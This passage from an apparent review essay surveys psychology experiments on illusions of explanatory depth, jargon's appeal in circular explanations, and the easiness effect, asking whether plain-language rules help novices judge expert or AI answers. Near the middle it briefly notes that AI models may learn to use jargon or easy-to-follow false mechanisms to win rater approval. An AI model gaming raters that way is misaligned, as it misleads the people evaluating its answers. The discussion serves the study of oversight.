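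The thesis also reports that people overrated their understanding of familiar film plots, contrary to the 2002 result, but not their understanding of common procedures. When the list of items included common procedures, the illusion disappeared altogether, which is hard to reconcile with the boiled egg example. The size of the illusion may depend a good deal on what else people are rating.

A novice evaluator who finds a specific gap in their understanding ("I can't see how the air gets from the lung to the skin") can ask the expert about it. This could improve what signal detection theory calls sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. An evaluator who just feels less sure of everything will probably be more hesitant about right and wrong answers alike, which would only move their criterion, the threshold for accepting an answer.

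### Whether humbler people judge better

The studies described so far measure only how people rate their own understanding. Research on political opinions also measures whether people change their minds when they discover that they understand less than they thought.

Fernbach and colleagues (2013) argued that people hold extreme views on policies partly because they think they know how the policies work. After participants had to explain in detail how a policy would work, they rated their own understanding lower and their attitudes became more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues found neither effect when participants instead listed reasons for their preferences.

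Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, tried to replicate the change in attitudes in three preregistered studies, with 306, 405 and 343 participants, and failed each time. A person can apparently admit to understanding a policy poorly and still support it just as strongly. This may not be irrational, since people often support a policy because of their values or because they trust its backers.

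Meyers and colleagues summarise 2020 work from the same laboratory on how people respond to expert advice. After failing to explain how trade with China affects the US economy, participants moved their opinions further towards a consensus of professional economists than towards an identical consensus of ordinary people. The same happened after they tried to explain something unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off. Deferring to economists on economics is generally sensible, but a novice evaluator has to catch the expert's mistakes, and someone who has just lost confidence may be more inclined to accept whatever the expert concludes.

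These experiments also differ from the novice evaluator's situation because participants explained things from memory, whereas an evaluator has an explanation in front of them and may understand it quite well. The researchers also didn't compare technical with plain wording. The experiments give good reason not to test an explanation by asking readers whether they understand it, but they can't show whether plain wording makes readers' answers more misleading.

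Asking readers to retell an explanation in their own words would test their understanding better than asking whether they understood it. However, people can retell a false explanation just as well as a true one. Researchers have also tried retelling as a remedy for jargon.

### Understanding that belongs to someone else

What others know also affects people's sense of their own understanding. Sloman and Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, invented scientific phenomena, such as a glowing rock and a weather system that rains helium, and described them briefly without explaining them. Some participants read that scientists understood the phenomenon, and others read that scientists did not. Since neither group had an explanation, both should have reported the same level of understanding.

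People rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher when they believed scientists understood it, although the differences were small and the ratings low, according to Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016). In the first experiment, with 69 people, the average rating was 2.42 out of 7 when scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.79 when they did not. The second experiment, with 106 people, added a condition in which scientists understood the phenomenon but the government kept the explanation secret. The average was 1.93 when the knowledge was open, 1.77 when it was secret and 1.63 when nobody had it. Sloman and Rabb concluded that other people's knowledge gives us a sense of understanding only if we could in principle access it.

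Two more experiments tested other possible explanations. In one, with 244 people, describing the phenomenon as easy or hard to understand made no difference, so participants were probably not just rating how understandable it was. In the other, 257 people read even shorter descriptions with a reminder that a description is not an explanation. Their ratings were still slightly higher when scientists understood the phenomenon (2.10 versus 1.90).

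But the results may have more to do with people losing confidence when experts don't understand something than with people gaining it when experts do. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan (2020), in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, repeated the experiment with students in China and added descriptions that gave no information about what experts knew. Across the 213 people in the main analysis, ratings of their own understanding averaged 2.88 when experts understood the phenomenon, 2.78 with no information and 2.60 when experts did not understand it. Compared with the no-information condition, only the drop when experts did not understand was significant. People seem to assume that somebody understands, and to rate their own understanding lower when they learn that nobody does. Participants also rushed through the survey, so the averages may be imprecise.

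Either way, novice evaluators rarely hear that experts do not understand the matter, which is the warning that lowers people's ratings of their own understanding. An expert or AI system that explains its answer normally presents itself as understanding the matter, whether or not the answer is right. Any confidence evaluators gain from this would then be about the same for right and wrong answers. A plain-language rule might add to that confidence by making expert knowledge look more accessible, but this is a guess based on a difference of 0.16 points in the result with secret knowledge. The same experiments suggest a simple safeguard, which is to require experts to say when their field does not know how something works.

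Search engines and AI may have a similar effect. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), as summarised by Zeveney and Marsh, found that people who had searched the internet for explanations became more confident that they could explain other, unrelated things. The 2026 essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as search engines and AI make outside knowledge easier to reach, partly because people may mistake a shallow explanation from a trusted source for a deep one. The essay argues for this prediction but does not measure the effect, and the largest set of experiments on learning from AI suggests something different.

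In *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the first few in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. In one, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for an imagined friend. Those who used ChatGPT spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things, and wrote shorter, less original advice. The pattern held when Melumad and Yun compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI summaries, and when the AI summaries came with live web links.

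People who learned from AI did not overrate their knowledge compared with people who searched the web. They said they had learned less and they wrote thinner advice, so their self-reports were somewhat informative. This doesn't contradict Fisher and colleagues, because both of Melumad and Yun's groups had access to outside knowledge and both may have overrated themselves compared with people who had none.

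In another of the experiments, 1,979 people received the same gardening facts, either as a set of linked websites or as one summary in the style of ChatGPT. The difference in what they reported learning must therefore have come from the presentation. A summary takes less work to read, and people may judge how much they have learned partly by how hard they worked. If so, readers of a very easy explanation might rate their understanding lower than Nguyen's account of clarity would predict. But the experiment did not compare technical with plain wording, and participants did not have to decide whether the gardening advice was correct.

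## Experiments that add technical language to explanations

Other psychologists have compared technical and plain wording directly by writing explanations of known quality, adding technical language to some, and asking people to rate each one. Most of the poor explanations are circular, meaning they restate what they should explain and give no mechanism. If technical language makes these look better, a plain-language rule should help people notice that they explain nothing.

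### Irrelevant neuroscience

Deena Weisberg, Frank Keil and colleagues published the best-known study of this kind in 2008. They used 18 findings from psychology, including the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation for this finding was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The circular explanation was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know than when judging what they know themselves, which only restates the finding. Some versions added that brain scans link the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which doesn't explain why people make the mistake.

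In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (2024), Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues report on an experiment with 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations, which averaged 0.88 on a scale from −3 to 3, to the circular ones, which averaged −0.28. Adding neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of circular explanations, but not the experts'. The experts thought it made the good explanations worse.

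Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, noticed that the neuroscience in the 2008 texts came in the middle, where it separated the word "because" from the restatement and made the circularity harder to see. They moved it to the end and ran four experiments with 385 American students. In the first, the irrelevant sentence raised ratings by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale, while replacing a circular explanation with a good one raised them by 0.70. In the second, the irrelevant sentence raised ratings by 0.48 points and the good explanation by 0.80.

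In all four experiments, the neuroscience had about the same effect for good and circular explanations. It mostly made students more willing to approve of any explanation (a shift in criterion) and had little effect on how well they told good ones from circular ones (their sensitivity). In three of the experiments, students who did better on reasoning problems were also more sensitive, but the neuroscience influenced them about as much as it did the other students.

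Explanations with added neuroscience are usually longer, and people like long explanations. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the two effects by writing long and short versions with and without neuroscience. Length and neuroscience each raised ratings by about 0.2 points, independently of each other.

In another of their experiments, 255 people chose between good and circular explanations. They generally chose the good one, except when the circular explanation mentioned neuroscience and the good one did not. Requiring a choice is useful because even someone who is generous to every explanation has to pick one. The result suggests that irrelevant neuroscience misleads people most when only the bad explanation includes it. A plain-language rule for every expert would remove this imbalance if it also removed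 the irrelevant material.

Väth and colleagues tried to replicate the 2008 result in two ways. In one, a lecturer in Göttingen gave each of 887 biology and biochemistry students one of the four "curse of knowledge" explanations between 2008 and 2022. On a scale from −2 to 2, the students rated the good explanation 0.83 on average without neuroscience and 0.28 with it. They rated the circular one close to zero either way. These were science students rating a single item, and the pattern varied a lot from year to year, settling only after about 400 ratings.

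The second attempt was an online experiment with 430 people, from some who had not finished high school to professors of neuroscience. They rated good explanations higher than circular ones, but the difference was small (0.89 against 0.20 on the scale from −3 to 3), and even some experts gave circular explanations a 2 or a 3. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. In the study's statistical model, it doubled the odds of a higher rating for someone with only a high school diploma, the same effect as replacing a circular explanation with a good one. The effect of neuroscience shrank as expertise increased, and reversed somewhere between a science degree and a doctorate in neuroscience. These estimates assume that the effect changes steadily from one level of expertise to the next.

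Väth and colleagues also cite *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023), a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants. Bennett and McLaughlin describe the effects as typically small or moderate and say that they don't objectively change understanding. The effects were stronger on satisfaction ratings than on jury verdicts or ratings of how convincing a text was. That is somewhat reassuring, because a novice evaluator has to give a verdict, and people may find an explanation satisfying without accepting its conclusion.

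A broader claim is that people prefer explanations that refer to a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology. This claim has a weaker replication record. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists only one attempt to repeat the 2016 study behind it, *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, and that attempt failed. However, its participants did not reliably prefer good explanations to bad ones either, so it may have been a poor test of both effects.

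### Simple words, pictures and equations

In a third experiment, with 159 people, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found no difference in ratings between explanations containing neuroscience jargon and explanations that referred to the brain in simple terms. An expert could therefore follow a plain-language rule by changing "frontal lobe circuitry" to "the front part of the brain", and the sentence would probably impress people just as much. To prevent this, the rule would also have to require experts either to leave out details that don't help explain anything or to say what each detail contributes.

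Some kinds of technical language raise ratings more than others. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues compared irrelevant neuroscience with irrelevant genetics, biochemistry, physics and mathematics. For example, some students read that a hormone receptor's gene expression affects people's responses to emotional messages. Neuroscience raised ratings by about a third of a point more than these other sciences, which raised them little more than irrelevant social science did. The students admired the other natural sciences almost as much as neuroscience, so prestige is unlikely to explain the difference. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues think people see the brain as the engine of the mind and therefore as the right place to look for an explanation of behaviour.

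Pictures of the brain affect readers much less than sentences about it. A widely cited 2008 experiment found that including a brain image with a news article about lie detection using brain scans raised readers' agreement with the article by 0.26 points on a four-point scale. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the experiment ten times with 1,971 people. When they combined their results with the original data, the difference shrank to 0.07 points, with a confidence interval that extended down to zero. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues likewise found that adding a brain image to a sentence about neuroscience raised ratings by only 0.05 points.

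Michael and colleagues ran five replications of the experiment on wording to test whether the public had grown wary of neuroscience since 2008, and found that it had not. Neuroscience language still raised satisfaction with bad explanations, by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale when they included the original result. They suggest that a picture may have added little to the news article because the article already contained neuroscience. A commentary on the website of the radio station KNKX (2013) adds that images may still sway people when they are prominent and people have no better way to judge the research. Novice evaluators often have no better way to judge it.

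Mathematics can impress people who cannot follow it. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one on how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random, with an equation "to describe sequential effects". The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and neither abstract had mentioned sequential effects.

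| Field of degree | People | Change in rated quality with the equation (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

The first two figures are not statistically significant, and 16 people are too few to show whether medical training protects anyone. Experience of reading research did not help, as the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Training in the subject of the nonsense seems to help, but novice evaluators don't have it.

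### How jargon hides a gap

Other research has found that jargon makes texts harder to understand and less appealing, which seems to contradict the findings above. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, tried to reconcile the two sets of results in nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 people. They noticed that the studies in which jargon helped had mostly added it to poor explanations and asked whether people were satisfied, while those in which it hurt had mostly replaced plain words with it in fairly complete explanations and asked whether people could understand them.

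One topic was why some candy gives off light when crushed. The circular explanation in plain language was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." A second version used jargon instead: "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released." (Electrons are the most familiar charged leptons.) A third kept the crushed candy and added the leptons and electromagnetic waves. None of the three explains how crushing candy could produce light. The complete explanation is that crushing hard sugar creates static electricity, the static discharges energy, and something absorbs that energy and gives it off again as visible light.

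Cruz and Lombrozo wrote similar sets of explanations for the crystals that form in wine and for a link between scented candles and bladder cancer. They tested circular explanations on 737 people, partial ones on 734 and complete ones on 733. Each person read one explanation per topic and rated it from 1 to 7. The table shows the average rating for the plain versions and how much adding jargon changed it.

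| Rating and type of explanation | Plain version | Jargon added | Jargon substituted for plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction: circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Satisfaction: partial | 3.91 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.31 |
| Satisfaction: complete | 4.40 | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.39 |
| Comprehensibility: circular | 4.25 | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.48 |
| Comprehensibility: partial | 4.82 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
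| Comprehensibility: complete | 5.23 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. When it replaced plain words, people found these explanations harder to understand and liked them more.

The last column is the closest to a plain-language rule in reverse, because the plain and technical versions were the same length. Complete explanations scored 1.59 points higher than circular ones in plain language, but only 0.80 points higher with jargon, about half as much. Comparing these differences with how much individual ratings varied gives a rough measure of sensitivity, about 0.9 for plain language and 0.5 for jargon. Someone who picked the more satisfying of two explanations, one complete and one circular, would choose the complete one about 74% of the time in plain language and 63% of the time with jargon.

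Different people rated the circular and complete explanations in separate experiments, so the comparison is approximate. But Cruz and Lombrozo then tested both kinds in a single experiment with 1,014 people and two more topics. Adding jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points and left satisfaction with complete ones almost unchanged.

Cruz and Lombrozo think people assume that the jargon supplies the missing step. Laypeople can see that a circular explanation in plain language leaves something out. But if they read that scented candles change "base excision repair" (one of the ways cells fix damaged DNA) and that this leads to bladder cancer, they may assume base excision repair is the link without knowing what it is. To test this, the researchers asked people whether each explanation had gaps. Jargon made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps, and had a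 weaker effect on complete ones. In a statistical analysis, the change in perceived gaps accounted for more than half of the jargon's effect on satisfaction. That analysis rests on correlations between people's answers, so it can't prove that seeing fewer gaps made them more satisfied.

Jargon made writers seem more expert whether or not their explanations were complete, but it did not make the complete explanations more satisfying. This is evidence against the rival account that jargon makes explanations more satisfying because people trust writers who sound like experts.

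Another possibility is that people learned something from the technical terms. A reader can tell from "base excision repair" that the candles interfere with some kind of repair. Cruz and Lombrozo therefore scrambled the letters of real terms to make meaningless ones, turning "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" in an explanation of food waste into "dryholysis and egenacidosis". The 509 people in this experiment still found circular explanations more satisfying, and thought they had fewer gaps, when they contained jargon. The same happened when 1,012 people read explanations written as social media posts, with invented words such as "bensatonicity". The invented terms raised satisfaction by roughly 0.4 points in the first of these experiments and 0.3 in the second, compared with 0.8 for real terms. Some of the difference may come from information in the real terms, although the experiments also differed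 in other ways.

This account may also explain why irrelevant genetics did so little to improve ratings of psychological explanations. A term can seem to fill a gap only if it looks like the kind of thing that belongs there, and most people probably think a brain region is a more plausible cause of a mental habit than a gene is. The account fits less well with Fernandez-Duque and colleagues' finding that neuroscience also improved ratings of good explanations. Those explanations were only a sentence or two long, so they may have had gaps too. But the partial explanations in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments also had gaps, and adding jargon did not make them more satisfying. People may simply like to hear that a mental process happens in the brain.

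### Asking people to explain for themselves

Cruz and Lombrozo tried two ways to get people to notice the gaps without removing the jargon. Both resemble the exercises researchers use to expose the illusion of explanatory depth.

In the first experiment, 1,026 people rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about it, and rated it again. For the explanation about candles, the question was how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate. Only the complete explanations contained the answer. Jargon raised satisfaction ratings of circular explanations by about 0.95 points before the question and about 0.55 points after it.

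However, the question did not seem to help people tell good explanations from empty ones. Satisfaction with explanations that contained jargon fell by about 0.2 points whether they were circular or complete, so the complete ones scored about 0.7 points higher both before and after the question. When the explanations were in plain language, the gap was already 1.4 points before the question. Removing the jargon therefore helped people tell complete explanations from circular ones much more than the question did. The question seems mainly to have made people more wary of jargon.

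In the test of the second remedy, 512 people read circular explanations with and without jargon and then wrote their own. Afterward, their satisfaction with the jargon versions fell by 0.42 points and their satisfaction with the plain versions rose slightly, so the advantage of jargon shrank from roughly 1.1 points to 0.5. The experiment included no complete explanations, so it can't show whether a good one would have kept its rating.

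People who had read jargon also expected others to think more highly of their explanations of the topic. But when 421 new participants rated explanations from 374 of the writers, the writers in every group turned out to have underestimated how good their explanations were. Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that jargon would make writers overestimate them.

Cruz and Lombrozo then looked at whether writers who expected higher ratings received them. Among people who had read jargon but did not use it in their own writing, the correlation between expected and actual ratings was close to zero before writing (0.06) and slightly higher afterward (0.16). Among people who had read plain explanations, it rose from 0.15 to 0.30. These analyses were exploratory and the correlations are weak, but they suggest that people predict their own performance better after trying to explain something, and that jargon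 can interfere with the prediction.

Only 22% of the explanations that people wrote after reading jargon contained jargon themselves. Readers rated these 0.92 points higher than explanations by people who had read plain texts. The explanations without jargon did not score significantly higher than that plain-text group. Repeating a technical term from an empty explanation can therefore pass on the explanation's appeal, even if neither the writer nor the next reader knows what the term means.

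### Asking for an expert

In the first three experiments, people who had read jargon were more likely to say that they wanted an expert's advice before deciding whether the explanation was true, which could protect a novice evaluator. Cruz and Lombrozo consider this a benefit because laypeople are usually poorly equipped to judge scientific explanations on their own. Easier texts, by contrast, can make people more willing to rely on their own judgment.

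So jargon can make people more satisfied with an empty explanation and also more aware that they need help. Whether this leads to better decisions depends on whom they can ask. A patient who gets a second opinion because the first doctor's explanation was incomprehensible may well be better off. But if the only available expert is the one whose answer is in question, deferring to experts means accepting that answer. The participants only said they would like advice, so the experiments don't show how many would have sought it.

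### From empty explanations to wrong answers

The results on circular explanations are the strongest experimental evidence for a plain-language rule. They also fit the break-even calculation, in which plain wording helps if enough flaws survive translation and readers notice more of them. A circular explanation should nearly always stay circular in an honest translation, because it contains no mechanism for the translator to leave out, and a translator who works only from the explanation can't add one. People can then see from the plain wording that the mechanism is missing. "Candy gives off light because crushing it can produce light" is unlikely to satisfy many readers, even those who know little physics.

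But none of these experiments asked people to separate true explanations from false ones. The good explanations of psychological findings came from researchers or textbooks. The bad ones restated real findings, and a circular explanation can accompany a correct answer. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, a 2018 paper on the same effect, notes that people's satisfaction with an explanation often has little to do with its accuracy. For instance, they also prefer explanations that are longer or name more causes. Cruz and Lombrozo acknowledge that they studied how people rate explanations, not the decisions people make with them.

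An expert who is wrong can also give a complete explanation. Suppose one explains the candy this way: "Crushing the candy rubs the pieces together. The rubbing makes the sugar hot enough to burn, and the tiny flames give off light." This is false, but it is in plain language and each step leads to the next, so a reader who checks it for gaps will not find one. In Cruz and Lombrozo's first three experiments, participants were, on average, most satisfied with complete explanations in plain language. If people respond to false explanations in the same way, a plain-language rule would make this one more appealing than a technical version of it.

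The ratings allow a rough estimate of how these two effects combine. Going from jargon to plain words lowered satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.40 points and raised satisfaction with complete ones by 0.39. Let s be the share of wrong answers that come with a circular explanation and r the share of right answers that do, and suppose that all other answers come with a complete one. If false explanations behave like true ones, plain language widens the average difference in satisfaction between right and wrong answers by

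0.79 × (s − r) points.

If 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones come with circular explanations, the difference in satisfaction between right and wrong answers widens by about 0.4 points. If the shares are equal, the difference doesn't change. If nobody gives circular explanations, right and wrong answers both become 0.39 points more satisfying, and the evaluator accepts more of both. The difference can even shrink, because experts who are right are sometimes bad at explaining why. A paediatrician who can tell at a glance that a baby is ill might say little more than "this baby looks ill", while a less skilled colleague gives a full but mistaken diagnosis.

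The rule is therefore most useful where wrong answers tend to come with empty explanations, as they might from someone who is bluffing. It helps less against a confident expert with a mistaken theory, or an AI system that can produce a plausible mechanism for almost any answer. Cruz and Lombrozo warn that AI models may learn to use jargon because people like explanations that contain it. If raters saw only plain explanations, a model would gain less by using a technical term to hide a gap, but it could still gain by filling the gap with a false mechanism that is easy to follow.

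## Experiments that make science texts easier to read

In the jargon experiments, people mostly rated how satisfying an explanation was, but a novice evaluator also has to decide whether to believe it. Since 2012, the psychologist Lisa Scharrer and colleagues in Germany have studied something closer to that decision. They give people without the relevant training a claim and an easy or difficult text that supports it, then ask how much they agree with the claim and whether they would trust their own judgment or consult an expert. People who read the easier texts tend to agree more and to rely more on their own judgment. The researchers call this the easiness effect.

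### Easy and difficult texts about health

For the first two experiments in *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) wrote short arguments for causal claims about medicine, which they had made up so that nobody could already know anything about them. The difficult versions were full of technical terms, which the easy versions replaced with familiar words. Participants found the easy arguments more persuasive. After reading them, they were also more confident in their own evaluation and less inclined to turn to an expert.

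Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017), in *When science becomes too easy*, then tested the effect with real articles. Fradera (2017) describes the design in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*. The participants were 73 Germans with an average age of 34 and a range of educational backgrounds. Each read four scenarios in which a friend with a health problem wanted to know whether a claim was true, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. An unaltered article about the relevant research followed each scenario. Two articles came from publications for experts, such as Springer Medizin, and two from the popular press, such as the tabloid Bild. Participants did not know where the articles came from. After reading each one, they considered how to advise the friend.

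People rated both kinds of article as credible, and both strengthened their belief in the claim. But after reading a popular article, they agreed with the claim more and were more confident in their verdict. They also had "a weaker desire to consult a more knowledgeable person", according to the paper, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* (2016). Fradera notes that they still admitted they were not completely sure.

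The expert articles also kept some technical detail that the popular ones left out, so the experiment can't show whether familiar words or missing details made people more confident.

### Readers who already have an opinion

People are more likely to already have an opinion about vaccines or the climate than about an invented medical claim. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, recruited 43 German students who firmly believed that humans are the main cause of current climate change. Each read four texts of about 240 words, supposedly to help a friend with an essay. Two texts fitted this belief, naming methane emissions or the clearing of forests as a major cause. The other two attributed climate change to cycles in the sun's activity or changes in the Earth's orbit. One text of each kind was easy to read, and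 the other was full of technical terms and abbreviations. The claim was always in plain words, so every reader could see which position the text supported.

The students also rated their agreement with each claim before reading about it, averaging about 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rose to 4.40 after an easy text and fell to 3.87 after a difficult one. So roughly two fifths of the gap between easy and difficult texts arose because the difficult texts lowered students' agreement from its starting level. When students explained their verdicts on difficult texts, about a third mentioned how hard the text was to understand.

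When the claim fitted what students already believed, they agreed more with the easy text, found its author more credible, trusted their own judgment more and were less keen to consult an expert. When the claim contradicted their beliefs, the wording had no detectable effect on any of these ratings. With so few participants, the evidence for this contrast is fairly weak for agreement, where it narrowly missed statistical significance, and stronger for credibility and the wish to consult an expert. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler think a claim that contradicts people's beliefs reminds them how little they know, much as a difficult text does.

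The claims that fitted the students' beliefs were broadly correct, and the other two were wrong. Easy wording therefore seems to have widened the gap between how much the students believed correct claims and wrong ones, which is what a plain-language rule is supposed to do. But it did so because these students started out with accurate beliefs. The researchers did not test anyone who was sure that the sun is responsible. Such a person might well find a text about solar cycles more convincing when it is easy to read, but not one about methane.

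According to Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, Goldberg and Carmichael (2017) found a different pattern in an experiment on political policies. Simple language raised people's ratings of policies they were inclined to support and lowered their ratings of policies they were inclined to oppose. Each policy text was either simple or complex throughout, so simple language may just have made it easier for people to tell which policies they agreed with. In that case, plain wording would have helped people apply the opinions they already had, whether or not those opinions were sound.

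### Why easy text feels true

The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease of taking in information, which Nguyen's account of clarity also draws on. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz et al., 2021), a review, lists five questions that people tend to ask when they judge whether a claim is true: whether it fits with what they know, is consistent, comes from a credible source, is believed by other people, and has enough evidence. People can answer each question by thinking it through or by relying on how easy the claim is to take in. A statement that contradicts something they know is harder to take in, and a story that contradicts itself is harder to follow, so ease is a "valid but fallible" sign of truth.

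Ease of reading is a fallible guide to truth because people notice the feeling of ease more readily than its source. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is a city in Chile" in colours that stood out from the background or nearly blended into it. *Processing of veracity cues*, a paper on memory and confidence, reports that people judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time and the easy-to-read ones true more often, whether or not they were true. Easy reading made people more inclined to accept statements (a shift in criterion, in signal detection terms) but no better at telling true ones from false ones (sensitivity).

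Unlike the colour of the print, plain wording can give readers information they would otherwise miss. A plain explanation therefore feels pleasantly easy to read and also makes the argument easier to follow. The feeling of ease should make readers more accepting of every claim. Following the argument could make them more accepting of sound claims and, if they can see what is wrong, less accepting of unsound ones.

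Easy text may also make the subject seem simple. Someone who has no trouble with a paragraph on blood pressure may conclude that they know enough to judge claims about it. This would explain the second half of the easiness effect, people's greater willingness to do without an expert. But how easily people can read a summary is a poor guide to how simple the subject is, because it depends mostly on who wrote the summary.

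According to Schwarz et al., most studies find that people rely less on how easily something comes to mind and more on its content when a topic matters to them personally or they want to be accurate. They do the reverse when distracted. These studies mostly measured ease of recall, not ease of reading, but they suggest that patients deciding about their own surgery may rely less on how easy a text feels to read than volunteers in an online experiment do.

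A glossary does not seem to make technical text feel easier. Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, had 650 Americans read paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Each paragraph either contained ten technical terms or used simpler words at the same length. People who read the technical versions gave them 4.57 out of 7 for how easy they were to take in, against 5.27 from those who read the simpler versions. Being able to bring up a definition by moving the cursor over a term made no difference, although some readers may not have looked at the definitions.

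People who found the text harder also resisted it more. They were more likely to say that it lacked credibility or pressured them to think a certain way, and they tended to see the technologies as riskier. Evaluators need some of this resistance to catch errors, but the researchers had taken their facts from reputable sources, so these readers were resisting information that was probably right. The link between difficulty and resistance is a correlation, so it cannot show which caused the other.

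### Warnings and labels

Scharrer's group has tried several kinds of warning to keep easy text from making people overconfident, but none has fully removed the effect.

In *Easy to Understand but Difficult to Decide* (Bromme, Britt and colleagues, 2013), presenting some claims as controversial reduced the influence of easy wording on agreement, but people were still less inclined to ask an expert after reading an easy text. In a 2014 experiment, the effect of easy wording also shrank only partly when readers learned that the topic was very complex.

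In *Judging scientific information*, Scharrer, Stadtler and Bromme (2019) gave readers a better basis for judging a text than how easy it was to read. In two experiments, with 48 and 53 students, they attributed health texts to more or less credible authors. Students agreed more with the more credible authors, especially in the second experiment, where the difference in credibility was greater. But they also agreed more with the easier texts, whoever had supposedly written them, so clear writing can partly make up for an author's low credibility.

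In *Watch Out*, Scharrer, Pape and Stadtler (2022) tested the kind of label that social networks attach to suspicious posts. Forty-one people without medical training read made-up health claims, some with a warning that independent fact-checkers disputed the information. The label lowered agreement and made people more eager to consult an expert. Easy texts kept their advantage over difficult ones with or without the label.

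All these measures gave readers information about a claim or its author, whereas Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, explained the easiness effect itself. They made short animated films about four published psychology studies. Each film had two versions, one scripted from the study's scientific abstract and the other from its plain-language summary, a non-technical account for the public. The 179 participants, all students of subjects other than psychology, watched either the four plain films or the four technical ones and rated them from 1 to 7. Some first watched a four-and-a-half-minute film that described the easiness effect, its causes and dangers, and ways to resist it.

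| Average rating (1 to 7) | Plain summary | Scientific abstract |
|---|---|---|
| The summary is comprehensible | 5.68 | 5.13 |
| The summary is trustworthy | 5.16 | 4.56 |
| I can judge whether the study is accurate | 3.52 | 3.11 |
| I can decide without further information | 3.14 | 2.92 (not significant) |

The film about the easiness effect made no significant difference to any of the three ratings that measured the effect. Trustworthiness ratings, for example, averaged 4.75 among participants who had seen the film and 4.90 among those who had not. The film may have been too short. Films that have reduced other biases often ran for half an hour or more and used everyday examples. The participants were also at home, where nobody could check that they were paying attention, and the experiment was too small to detect a slight effect.

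Warnings have had limited success against other kinds of fluency too. People tend to believe statements they have seen before. Schwarz et al. report that telling people beforehand that some statements will be false weakens this tendency but doesn't remove it, and that telling them afterwards has no discernible effect. But when readers realise that a text is hard to read because of its font, the difficulty stops influencing their judgment. A note beside a simplified text, saying that an editor had made it easy to read and that the subject was not easy, might similarly stop the ease from influencing readers, but the experiments here did not test one.

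Even a successful warning would not necessarily help a novice evaluator. A fact-checker's label helps because somebody has already found that the claim is doubtful. A general warning about easy texts, like Nguyen's advice to be suspicious of effortless ideas, doesn't identify which claims are doubtful.

### Plain summaries and larger experiments

Plain-language summaries are a realistic test of a plain-language rule because journals already publish them beside technical abstracts. In *Straight From the Scientist's Mouth*, Kerwer, Chasiotis and colleagues (2021) had 166 people read both kinds in a preregistered experiment. People found the plain summaries easier to understand and understood the findings more accurately. They considered the plain summaries more credible and felt more confident about making a decision without an expert, as the easiness effect predicts. But they were more interested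 in reading the full article. If clarity made people stop thinking too soon, as Nguyen suggests it can, they should have been less interested. In the later experiment with films, Salzmann and colleagues found no difference in how likely people said they were to look for more information.

Markowitz (2024) asked whether AI could write such summaries. Participants read summaries of papers from *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal, in either the journal's version or a simpler one by a GPT model, and then judged the authors' intelligence and trustworthiness. According to Salzmann and colleagues, the AI texts were easier to read and helped people understand the science better, but they also contributed to the easiness effect. Markowitz had told participants to base their judgments on how the summary was written. That is reasonable in a study of impressions, but it makes the results a poor guide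 to what people do when trying to find out whether something is true.

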